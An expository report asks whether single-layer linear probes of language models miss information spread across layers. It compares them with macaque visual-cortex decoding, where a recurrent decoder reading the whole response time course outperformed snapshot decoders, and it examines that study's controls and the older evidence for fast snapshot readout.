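# Do single-layer probes of language models miss information spread across layers? A comparison with decoding from macaque visual cortex

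## How probes read a language model and decoders read visual cortex

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. The property might be whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a user's request is dangerous. Neuroscientists use the same tool on brain recordings and call it a decoder. In both fields the classifier is usually a snapshot decoder, meaning that it receives one state at a time. In a language model, the snapshot is the activity at one layer, which is one of several dozen processing steps between input and output. In the brain, it is the activity in one brief interval, or an average over a slightly longer one.

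In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) gave neuroscientists a reason to doubt this practice. Their decoder that used the whole time course of a response in macaque visual cortex identified the category of the viewed object on 42.5% of trials, compared with roughly 25% for decoders given one moment or an average. This report asks whether probes that read one layer of a language model miss information in the same way. Answering that requires some knowledge of both kinds of recording and of the tool used to analyze them.

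### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activity distinguishes conversations about medical emergencies from conversations about dinner plans. She collects a few thousand conversations, labels each one 1 or 0, runs them through the model and saves the activity at a chosen layer as a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, d is 4,096. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

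score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Another function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels, using the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The language model itself does not change. With more than two classes, each class gets its own set of weights. If a weighted sum and a threshold can separate the classes, the property is linearly decodable at that layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the search for good weights cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

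A probe with 4,096 weights and only a thousand training conversations can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularisation reduces this overfitting by adding a penalty for large weights. Ridge regularisation, which Anthes and colleagues used for their linear decoders, penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the researcher chooses how strong the penalty is.

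To check whether a probe works beyond its training examples, the researcher scores it on a test set that plays no part in training. Choices such as the strength of the penalty need a separate validation set, because tuning on the test data inflates the result. Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed (2022) make this point about brain decoding in *Beyond the brain-computer interface*, and it applies equally to picking a layer. Where data is scarce, cross-validation makes better use of it. The researcher splits the examples into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until every part has served as the test set, and averages the scores.

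The monkeys in the macaque study saw every image many times, so Anthes and colleagues held out all the trials for an image together, so that the decoder was tested only on images it had not been trained on. If they had split the trials at random, a decoder could have scored well by recognising a particular photograph of a dog from the training set, rather than dogs in general.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is easy to interpret when the classes are balanced and the chance level is known (1% with 100 equally common categories). For detectors of rare events, researchers often prefer AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many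 dangerous cases when its operator sets the threshold high enough to make false alarms rare.

Even a good held-out score needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small digit-recognition network before training it, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another check, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how well it does by memorisation alone.

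### One vector per token

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and think of it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Leaving out some rescaling, one step looks like this:

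hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, which moves content between tokens, and mₗ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Together aₗ and mₗ make up the layer's update. Because this step repeats at every layer, the state at any layer equals the original token vector plus every update up to that layer (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

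Attention assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, blends information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The last token of a long question can therefore carry information about the whole question, and a probe on that one vector reads far more than one word. However, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an attention head at layer 3 can draw only on what earlier tokens' streams contain at that same depth. If an earlier token's stream acquires a fact only at layer 20, the head at layer 3 must operate without it or recompute it.

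Each layer adds to the stream, so information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues note. They saw hints that some components do this, apparently to free up room. Neighbouring states are also very similar. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and compared each number in the stream with its own value one step later. The correlations started above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose from there. This suggests that a probe may gain little from a second layer, although a small update can still carry the property of interest.

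### Why probes usually read one layer

The practice of probing each layer separately began with Alain and Bengio, who fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image classifiers and compared the scores. They likened their probes to thermometers placed at many different locations. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. They wanted a separate score for each layer, whereas a joint decoder fitted on all the layers at once would have given only one score for the whole network.

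Safety researchers use the same design for a different purpose. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write the training conversations, removed those that could be classified from a few telltale words, and tested the probes on six other collections, including medical records and red-teaming prompts. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which the team had chosen by cross-validation with an early version of the probe. They ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, using roughly a millionth of the compute. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

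These probes already combine information across tokens. A conversation has hundreds of tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues tried several ways of pooling them, from a plain average to a learned weighting, but kept the layer fixed throughout their main experiments. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which informed the misuse detectors Google has deployed, also uses elaborate methods to pool tokens from a single layer in the middle of the model.

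Researchers probe single layers partly because it takes little computation. The monitored model computes its activity anyway, so a probe adds almost no work. Concatenation, which joins the vectors of several layers end to end, would turn the 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B into 131,072 across its 32 layers, with as many weights to fit and a greater risk of overfitting. Researchers who test every layer often report only the best one, as Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did in *What do your logits know?* for models that answer questions about images. The best layer's result is a sensible summary of such a test, but it doesn't show how well a probe would do with two layers together.

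### Recording from the ventral stream

Object recognition in primates depends heavily on the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas running from V1 at the back of the brain through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. V1 responds mostly to simple local features such as edges, while decoders read an object's category best from IT. Signals take about 10 milliseconds to pass from one area to the next, according to *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018), and reach IT some 70 to 100 milliseconds after light hits the eye. Anthes and colleagues found the same order in their recordings, and category decoding in IT peaked around 150 milliseconds after the image appeared.

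They recorded from two macaques with Utah arrays, small grids of electrodes implanted in the cortex, each with 64 channels. One animal had eight arrays in V1, three in V4 and five in IT, and the other had seven in V1, four in V4 and four in IT. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixation point while 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 categories, appeared for 250 milliseconds each.

An electrode's voltage can be filtered into two signals. The slow part, below 200 hertz, is the local field potential (LFP), which sums the activity of many cells near the electrode, including the input they receive. The fast part, between 500 and 5,000 hertz, gives multi-unit activity (MUA), the pooled spiking of a few neurons close by. Anthes and colleagues relied mainly on the LFP because it was less noisy in their data. They averaged it into 10-millisecond bins, each giving a vector with one number per working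 channel, at most 320 for IT in the first animal. A probe on a language model gets every number in the residual stream, whereas an array samples a few sites in an area that holds vastly more neurons.

Many analysts average the response over a window of about 100 milliseconds, often from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears. This suppresses noise and fits the long-standing view that a single forward sweep of activity gives IT a finished description of the object. Others fit a separate decoder to each time bin and plot accuracy against time. Anthes and colleagues did this every 5 milliseconds to chart when category information arrives in each area. *Macaque spatiotemporal neural dynamics during perception of object-object occlusion images* describes a related design, in which researchers trained linear classifiers at one moment and tested them at others to see whether the pattern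 for an object stays the same. None of these methods lets a decoder compare one moment of a response with another, since even an average, which includes many moments, discards their order.

### From time bins to layers

Applying the macaque result to language models assumes that a time bin in IT corresponds to a layer, and that the time course of a response corresponds to the stack of layers. This correspondence is a hypothesis, and vision scientists more often match layers to brain areas. In *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, for instance, the early layers of an image network best predicted V1 and V2, the intermediate layers V4, and the deep layers IT.

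The argument for matching layers to time starts from recurrence. Neurons within an area excite and inhibit one another, so their activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. As *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains, a recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be rewritten as an equivalent feedforward network with one layer per time step. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) applied this idea to the ventral stream, which has only about half a dozen areas but resembles a very deep network when unrolled in time. A deep residual network is in turn formally equivalent to a shallow recurrent one. This equivalence holds only if the layers share their weights, but each layer of an ordinary language model has its own.

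Some researchers extend the analogy by treating the residual stream as a dynamical system. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes the states of successive layers as a trajectory, because each update resembles one step in numerically solving a differential equation. Fernando and Guitchounts borrowed their methods directly from neuroscience, though they acknowledge that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time.

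Two differences besides the weights also call for caution. Recordings from a monkey vary between viewings of the same image, so a second time bin can help a decoder simply because it is a second noisy measurement. A language model's activity is identical, apart from rounding, each time it processes the same text. Text also has its own order, the sequence of tokens, which a still photograph lacks. The comparison here holds the text fixed and follows a token's state through the layers.

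### Present, readable, used

Saying that a network "encodes" a property can mean three different things. Information about the property is *present* if some method, however complex, could predict the property from the network's activity better than chance. It is *readable* by a given decoder if that decoder, once trained on the available data, predicts the property in new cases. The network *uses* the information if changing it within the activity would change what the network goes on to do.

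Information can become easier to decode even as the amount of it decreases. A layer that receives its input only from the layer below cannot contain more information about the image than that layer did, yet Alain and Bengio's probes improved with depth. They illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Usable information formalizes this distinction by measuring information relative to a stated family of decoders. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that information is absent, since a different decoder might have succeeded.

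A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models a yes-or-no question about one object in a picture, and their linear probes still recovered the colours and materials of the background objects, which were irrelevant to the question, with near-perfect accuracy. To test for use, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by removing the direction a probe has found and checking whether the model's output changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues caution that no change is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in a second form elsewhere.

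Whether a network uses the information a decoder reads matters more for some purposes than for others. If a dangerous request can be detected from activity at two layers together but not from either alone, a safety monitor can detect it whether or not the model ever combines the two. A theory of how IT or a language model computes requires evidence that the information is used. So far, joint decoders that outperform decoders of a single snapshot have shown only that more information can be read.

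## The case from macaque cortex that the time course carries more than any moment

Neuroscientists who average a response over about 100 milliseconds usually assume that a single forward sweep produces the final response pattern in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Hung, Kreiman and colleagues supported this view in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* by decoding objects from about 100 neurons in windows as short as 12.5 milliseconds. If this view is right, a decoder that averages over the sweep should lose very little information.

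Anthes and colleagues tested this assumption on their recordings from two macaques. They first looked for the times when V4 activity helps predict IT activity. Then they compared decoders that receive a single pattern from IT with a decoder that receives the whole response.

Each full session showed all 1,000 photographs three times, in runs of four with short gaps between them. Monkey F completed 16,478 viewings over six sessions, or about 16 per photograph. Monkey N completed 11,998 over four sessions, after the researchers discarded two others because of recording problems. The decoders predicted the category from a single viewing. Scores around 25% are far above the 1% expected from guessing but leave much room for improvement.

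### Two waves from V4 to IT

Activity in IT at one moment resembles activity in IT slightly earlier, so a model can predict much of it without any help from V4. To find out what V4 adds, Anthes and colleagues fitted two linear models for each IT array, each target time t and each delay d:

Base model: Yₜ ≈ W Yₜ₋d

Extended model: Yₜ ≈ Wᵣ Yₜ₋d + Wᵢ Xₜ₋d

Y is the activity on the electrodes of the IT array, X is the activity on all the V4 electrodes, and each W is a table of fitted weights. V4's contribution is the extra variance that the extended model explains. Economists devised this method, known as Granger causality, to test whether one time series improves forecasts of another beyond those based on the second series' own past. The researchers ran it for target times from 0 to 300 milliseconds after the photograph appeared and delays from 2 to 80 milliseconds, both in steps of 2, for a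 total of 6,040 combinations.

In every IT array, V4 activity helped to predict IT activity at two clusters of times, where a single sweep would be expected to produce one. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at about 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity around 80 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity about 40 milliseconds later. Both clusters fall largely within the time window that analysts usually average over.

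The two waves also differ in content. The weights from V4 to IT were similar within each cluster and dissimilar between clusters. The researchers then used each model's predictions to build a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different the responses to every pair of photographs are. Two tables match when the same pairs are similar in both, whatever the units of measurement, so this method can compare a brain area with an artificial network. Tables from the early models most resembled those from the early layers of ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, where simple visual features dominate, while tables from the late models most resembled those from its late layers, which group photographs by category.

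These results are correlational, as Anthes and colleagues acknowledge. A third area could drive V4 and then IT with a lag, and the models would wrongly attribute its effect on IT to V4. But the signals recorded directly in IT showed the same shift in content in both animals, from a brief early period that resembled ResNet18's early layers to a later one that resembled its late layers. If IT sorts photographs by simple features at 74 milliseconds and by category at 120, decoding weights that work well at one moment may work badly at the other, and averaging over time mixes the two signals.

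### A decoder for the whole response

The snapshot decoders were linear. For one of them, Anthes and colleagues tried each of 20 bins, 10 milliseconds long, between 50 and 240 milliseconds and kept the best. Another received the average response from 70 to 170 milliseconds. The joint decoder was a small recurrent neural network that received the 20 bins in order.

At each bin, a linear layer first compresses the activity of all the IT channels into 32 numbers. This bottleneck limits how many weights the network has to fit. During training, the network also drops a random 30% of these numbers at each step, a standard protection against overfitting. The 32 numbers then go to 64 gated recurrent units, each of which holds one value as a running memory. A unit updates its value by the rule

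new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate

where the candidate is a proposed replacement and z is a gate between 0 and 1. The network calculates both from the current input and from the values that the units already hold. With z near 1 the unit keeps its memory, and with z near 0 it overwrites it. Only after the last bin does a final linear layer turn the 64 values into probabilities for the 100 categories, so anything useful from the first bin has to survive 19 more updates.

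The network uses the same weights at every bin, but it can still treat bins differently. Its units' values change over the sequence and can come to reflect each bin's position in it.

For monkey F, the results with the local field potential were as follows:

| Input from IT | Decoder | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single 10 ms bin | Linear | 23.5% |
| Average over 70–170 ms | Linear | 24.6% |
| The same average, repeated 20 times | Recurrent | 25.4% |
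| 20 bins, in random order during training | Recurrent | 30% |
| 20 bins, in their true order | Recurrent | 42.5% |

Monkey N's recordings showed the same pattern. Multi-unit activity in both animals did too, except that the average did better than the best single bin. The advantage of the whole time course therefore does not depend on one animal or one kind of signal.

### What the controls exclude

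The recurrent network might have outperformed the linear decoder only because it is a more powerful classifier than a weighted sum. To test this, Anthes and colleagues trained the same network on the average pattern, fed in unchanged 20 times. With this constant input it scored 25.4%, less than a percentage point above the linear decoder, so the extra capacity is of almost no use on a static pattern.

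The comparison is not quite even, though, because the average covers 100 milliseconds, while the full network received bins from 50 to 240 milliseconds, including much late activity that the average left out. An average over the whole period would have been a closer match. Late activity alone can't explain the difference, since no single bin in the same range exceeded 23.5%, but it may well have added to what the network accumulated.

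In the shuffling control, the researchers put the 20 bins in a new random order each time a trial came up in training, then tested the network on trials in their true order. Accuracy fell to 30%. They take this as further evidence that the trajectory matters, not just the set of patterns. But shuffling removes two different things at once, so the drop alone doesn't show that the order of the states carries the missing 12 points.

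Suppose that high activity on a channel is evidence for a dog at 80 milliseconds but evidence against one at 120 milliseconds. A decoder could then add up the evidence from the two bins without comparing them, as long as it applied the right weight at each time. If instead the level of activity is uninformative at both times and only a rise from the first to the second indicates a dog, no decoder restricted to one bin could succeed. A network trained on shuffled bins fails in both cases because it can't distinguish an 80-millisecond bin from a 120-millisecond one. Anthes and colleagues also standardised each channel separately within each time bin, which makes the bins even harder to distinguish because it removes the typical rise and fall of the response that might have indicated the time.

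Shuffling therefore can't distinguish information in the order of the states from separate evidence in bins whose code changes. A linear decoder on all 20 bins joined end to end would help, because it would add up the evidence from every bin with weights suited to that bin. With up to 320 IT channels in monkey F, it would have up to 6,400 inputs. If it came close to 42.5%, the recurrent network's ability to combine bins in more complicated ways would explain little of the gain. Averaging the outputs of 20 separate decoders, one per bin, would be a stricter comparison, since none of them could relate one bin to another. The methods section describes neither approach. It does describe a linear decoder on two concatenated bins, taken from the early and late waves, but that decoder leaves out the other 18 bins.

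Another set of networks received only the change from each bin to the next. A recurrent network can add up these changes and recover the whole course except its starting point, so this input does not isolate movement from position.

The arrays in IT lie some distance apart, and the response reaches them at slightly different times, so no single 10-millisecond bin is best for every site. In the multi-unit results, a decoder with all 20 bins could therefore gain simply by reading each site at its own best moment. To check this, Anthes and colleagues trained smaller recurrent networks on one array at a time, with 8 numbers in the bottleneck and 16 gated units. For every array and both kinds of signal, networks given the full time course outperformed networks given the average. Delays between arrays can't explain that result, though small delays between electrodes in the same array might still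 contribute.

The reported scores are also probably too high. The researchers stopped training each recurrent network when its accuracy on the validation fold was best, then reported accuracy on those same folds, so the scores partly reflect chance. Choosing the linear decoder's best single bin on the same folds inflates its score in a similar way. A separate test set would have avoided both problems. But this flaw is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points, because the constant-input network had the same advantage and scored within a point of its linear counterpart.

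### How far noise averaging could go

Extra bins can help a decoder simply as repeated noisy measurements, and some arithmetic shows how large this benefit can be.

Suppose a channel responds to dogs with an extra signal s in each of 20 bins, on top of random noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise is independent across bins, averaging leaves the signal at s and reduces the noise to σ/√20, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. If the average responses to two equally common categories differ by half a standard deviation of the noise in each bin, the best decoder for one bin is right about 60% of the time. The best decoder for all 20 bins is right about 87% of the time, even though every bin carries the same signal.

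Plain averaging recovers all of this benefit only if the code stays the same across bins. If the channel's response to dogs is +s in the first ten bins and −s in the last ten, the average signal is zero and a decoder of the average performs at chance. A decoder with a separate weight for each bin can flip the sign of the last ten and recover the full factor of 4.5. It would outperform a decoder of any single bin, and outperform a decoder of the average by even more, without using any information about order.

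Real noise is not independent from bin to bin. Anthes and colleagues themselves note that neural measurements are correlated over time, which is why they included IT's own past in their V4 models. If the noise in every pair of bins has a correlation of 0.5, the improvement from 20 bins falls from a factor of 4.5 to

√(20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)) ≈ 1.4

and accuracy in the two-category example reaches only about 63%.

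Averaging the macaque responses from 70 to 170 milliseconds combines ten bins of data. If the code were static, with equally strong signals and independent noise in each bin, this would raise the signal-to-noise ratio about threefold. In monkey F, averaging raised accuracy by only about one point over the best single bin, which rules out such a code for these recordings. Noise shared across bins would explain the small gain, but then the recurrent network would also gain little from repeated measurement of a static code. Together with the change in content between the early and late waves, these results fit a code that changes during the response.

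Shared noise is another possible explanation. The local field potential contains slow fluctuations, and a bin at 50 milliseconds comes before most of the response in IT. That bin may contain almost no information about the photograph, but it shares some of the noise in later bins. A decoder could therefore remove part of that noise by subtracting the early bin from a later one. This would be joint information in the strict sense, because the early bin would be useful only in combination with another. It would also be a much less interesting finding than the brain encoding categories in its dynamics. The published controls do not rule out this explanation, and shuffling would disrupt this effect as well.

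The result is solid as a claim about decoding. Anthes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the dynamics themselves carry categorical information. That claim depends on which aspects of the dynamics the network relies on, which they leave for future work.

### Training at one moment and testing at another

Neuroscientists use cross-temporal decoding to test directly whether a code changes over time. A researcher trains a decoder on activity from one time bin and tests it on separate trials at every bin. Repeating this for each training bin gives a square grid of scores, with training time on one axis and testing time on the other. If the code is static, a decoder trained at any time works at every time when the information is present. If the code changes, scores are high along the diagonal, where the two times match, and low elsewhere. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal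 cortex* (Stokes, 2015) describes this diagonal as the hallmark of dynamic coding.

A low score away from the diagonal can reflect a weak signal at the time of testing rather than a change in the code. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* (2015) therefore counts a code as dynamic only if decoding from one time to another is significantly worse than decoding within either of the two times.

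*Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex* (Meyers, Freedman and colleagues, 2008) applied cross-temporal decoding to IT and to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions and working memory. Monkeys saw a picture of a cat, a dog or a blend of the two, waited one second, and then judged whether another picture belonged to the same category. The researchers trained decoders on pictures derived from some cats and dogs and tested them on pictures derived from others, to reduce the influence of visual resemblance. In both areas, the decoders did best when they were trained and tested on activity from the same point in the trial.

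Fatigue in a fixed group of neurons could produce such a pattern. To test this, Meyers and colleagues took random samples of 256 neurons and removed the 64 that best distinguished cats from dogs in one 150-millisecond bin. Decoding got worse around that bin but hardly changed at other times, so different neurons carried the category at different moments, even while the picture on the screen stayed the same. The code for the individual picture changed much less, however, and in IT a decoder trained while the monkey viewed the first picture also worked fairly well during the second.

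The neural code can change quickly. In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013) recorded 627 prefrontal neurons while monkeys saw one of three cues that told them which picture to look for later. A decoder trained on activity between 100 and 150 milliseconds after the cue could identify the cue until about 200 milliseconds, then fell to chance. Decoders trained at later times did at least as well, so the information was still present. By 400 milliseconds the code had settled, and a decoder trained at that point kept working into the delay that followed.

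Later studies found prefrontal codes that were partly stable over time. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017), in *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, trained prefrontal decoders to read the direction in which a field of dots was moving. From about a quarter of a second after the dots appeared, a decoder trained at almost any time did better than chance at almost any other. Decoders lost no significant accuracy at 70% of the other testing times when the dots stayed on the screen during the delay, and at 33% when the monkeys had to remember the direction. *Cycles of goal silencing and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving* (2023) found both a changing code and a sustained one in the same prefrontal population, at different stages of a multi-step task.

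A decoder can sometimes keep the same weights even when the pattern of activity changes. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) reviews evidence that some prefrontal activity drifts while staying within a stable subspace. This means that certain weighted sums of the neurons' activity continue to represent the same information as the activity of individual neurons changes, so a decoder can use those sums throughout.

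The evidence for IT is mixed. *The neural decoding toolbox*, which documents a software package, gives an example from IT in which the patterns change only slightly over time. That example and the study by Meyers and colleagues both follow the response over hundreds of milliseconds, whereas Anthes and colleagues concentrate on the first quarter of a second, when a code is most likely to be changing. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* (2023) likewise reports rich dynamics in monkey prefrontal cortex during and just after a cue, followed by relative stability.

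Anthes and colleagues do not describe a cross-temporal test of their category decoders. Their 10-millisecond bins would suit one, and it would show directly how fast the best weights change and so how much is lost by using a single set of weights. The test would have to be run on each array separately, because a diagonal can also appear when activity merely moves from one place to another. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) recorded magnetic signals outside the heads of 15 people as they looked at objects. For objects in plain view, the grid was narrow and diagonal until about 140 milliseconds. The researchers attributed this to signals passing through a chain of areas, which would not require the code within any one area to change.

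### A changing code in the locust

Some of the most detailed work on neural codes that change over time comes from insects. When a locust smells something, about 800 projection neurons in its antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in the brain, respond with a pattern that changes over time even if the odour stays constant. Mazor (2005), in *Neural Dynamics and Population Coding in the Insect Brain*, pooled recordings of 99 of these neurons across ten animals and five odours. No more than about 10% of the neurons fired reliably in any 50-millisecond bin, but more than half did so at some point during the response.

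Mazor treated the activity in each time bin as a point in a space with 99 dimensions, one for each neuron's firing rate, and the response as a path through that space. A simple classifier assigned each trial to the odour whose typical pattern for that bin was nearest. During the first second of the response to a short puff, the classifier was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When Mazor instead compared each bin with the typical patterns from 150 milliseconds earlier or later, accuracy fell to between 52% and 56%.

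The odours were easiest to tell apart while the response was changing. During a three-second puff, activity settled into a steady pattern after about two seconds. That pattern still differed between odours, but accuracy dropped to around 80%, and two chemically similar alcohols became hard to distinguish. *A spatiotemporal coding mechanism for background invariant odor recognition* (2013) describes the locust's transient responses in the same way, and adds that their patterns repeat from trial to trial and carry the odour's intensity as well as its identity.

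The locust data support the claim that a changing response can be richer than a steady one, but they are much weaker support for joint decoding. Mazor's classifier used one 50-millisecond bin at a time and was nearly perfect when given the right template for that bin. Five odours are far easier to tell apart than 100 object categories, and a joint decoder had little room to improve on that result. Still, the data show that a code can change quickly without spreading its information across time in a way that a snapshot decoder would miss.

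Kenyon cells, the neurons that receive the projection neurons' output, seem to work much like Mazor's classifier. They fired mostly at the start of an odour and again, less strongly, after it ended. In the last eight seconds of a ten-second puff, they were almost as quiet as with no odour. Inhibition in the second half of each 50-millisecond cycle of activity largely erases the input a Kenyon cell has accumulated, so each cell reads the changing code one cycle at a time.

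## The case from visual neuroscience that a snapshot is enough

Many vision scientists believe the areas that receive signals from IT need to do little more than the locust's Kenyon cells do. In their view, the ventral stream turns an image into a pattern of activity from which a single neuron could identify the object by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. One short window of that activity, at the right time, would then contain everything a later area needs.

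This view rests partly on the speed of recognition. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, note that monkeys can report what a picture shows about 250 milliseconds after it appears, and people after about 350. Some of that time is spent making the response, which leaves less than 200 milliseconds for seeing the object. The eyes also move to a new point every 200 to 500 milliseconds. These figures are evidence against a slow code, but not against one that unfolds within the first 200 milliseconds, which is most of the period that Anthes and colleagues decoded.

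### Untangling objects

An object almost never casts the same image on the retina twice. A car can be near or far, to the left or the right, side-on or facing the viewer, and each view activates a different set of cells. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the problem geometrically, treating a neural population's response to an image as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the car moves or turns, the point moves too, and the points for all possible views form a curved surface, or manifold. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball.

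A linear decoder compares a weighted sum of the cells' activity with a threshold, so its boundary is always flat. Suppose two cells respond to a car with activity (1, 0) in one position and (0, 1) in another, and to a plane with (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights and threshold separates the cars from the planes. But if a cell in the next area responds to the absolute difference between the two cells' activities, its activity is 1 for both views of the car and 0 for both views of the plane, so a threshold of one half separates them.

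On this account, each area of the ventral stream applies nonlinear steps of this kind, and the surfaces become flatter and further apart until a flat boundary can separate them in IT. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) had introduced the term "object tangling" for this problem. The steps make information about the object easier to read but don't add any, as in the image networks that Alain and Bengio probed.

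If IT has finished untangling the objects by some moment, its activity at that moment is in a form that lets a decoder identify the object without a second moment. A second moment could still help the decoder overcome noise, so a joint decoder could score higher without contradicting the account.

### How much a few milliseconds contain

Hung and colleagues supplied the best-known evidence for fast readout. Two monkeys looked at 77 grey-scale pictures in eight groups, such as toys, vehicles and human faces, each shown for 93 milliseconds. The researchers recorded from sites in IT one after another and combined the responses as if they came from a single viewing. A linear classifier using 256 sites and a single 12.5-millisecond bin, starting 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared, named the right group 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Each site fired an average of 0.18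 spikes in that bin, so most sites fired no spikes.

In *Information in the neuronal representation of individual stimuli...*, Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997) report a similar result for individual cells. Over intervals of about 20 milliseconds, the neurons behaved almost like on-off switches. Their firing was also less noisy than a Poisson process, the usual model of spikes that occur at random around an average rate. A decoder can therefore get more information from a very short sample than the small number of spikes would suggest.

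The study by Hung and colleagues did the most to establish the case for a snapshot, but the figure most often associated with it, 94% correct, comes from a joint decoder. The researchers counted spikes in four consecutive 50-millisecond bins, from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and gave the classifier all four sets of counts together. It received 1,024 numbers from 256 sites and could weight each bin separately. They also varied the bin size within the same 200 milliseconds, using 128 sites. Bins of 12.5 to 50 milliseconds gave better results than longer ones, including a single count over the whole window, so the decoder gained from keeping different moments separate.

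The evidence for untangling is stronger. At 71 further sites, Hung and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures at one size and position and tested it at others, and performance fell by less than 10%. More flexible, nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones with more than 64 sites. If the objects were still tangled in IT, the nonlinear classifiers should have done better.

The task was fairly easy, though. In most tests the classifier had been trained on other viewings of the same 77 pictures, and the monkeys had seen each picture about 30,000 times at the standard size and position. Accuracy was only slightly lower when the researchers excluded 30% of the pictures from training, so memory for particular photographs is unlikely to explain the result.

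### Predicting what people find difficult

A classifier can accurately identify objects from IT activity without working the way the brain does. Majaj, Hong and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple readout is more accurate on the things people find easier, in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates Accurately Predict...* (2015).

They made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional models, placing each object on an unrelated background and varying its position, size and angle to different degrees. In all, 104 people saw images for 100 milliseconds each and picked the object from eight choices. Some had to distinguish categories such as cars, boats and animals, while others had to distinguish eight individual cars or eight individual faces. The results gave 64 scores in d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes a target from the alternatives. A d′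 of 0.5 corresponds to about 60% correct when guessing gives 50%, and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. People averaged 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for cars and 0.50 for faces.

Two monkeys saw the same images while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The researchers took each site's mean firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds, averaged it over typically about 50 viewings of each image, and trained linear decoders for the same 64 tests. They then correlated the decoders' ranking of the tests with the human ranking. An individual person's ranking typically correlated with the whole group's at 0.93. Decoders using about 100 or more IT sites had correlations within the range for individual people. Decoders using V4, raw pixels or a simulated V1 did not, however many sites or features they used.

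Majaj and colleagues also tested whether timing mattered. They divided the 100-millisecond window into two, four, six, eight and ten bins and gave the decoder all the bins together. The decoder's match with people didn't measurably change. Of the older work, this test comes closest to the comparison Anthes and colleagues made, and its result favours the snapshot.

But a decoder could improve equally on all 64 tests without changing its ranking of them, so the unchanged correlation doesn't show that the extra bins left accuracy unchanged. Majaj and colleagues rightly conclude only that the simple readout is sufficient to predict behaviour and that the more elaborate codes remain possible.

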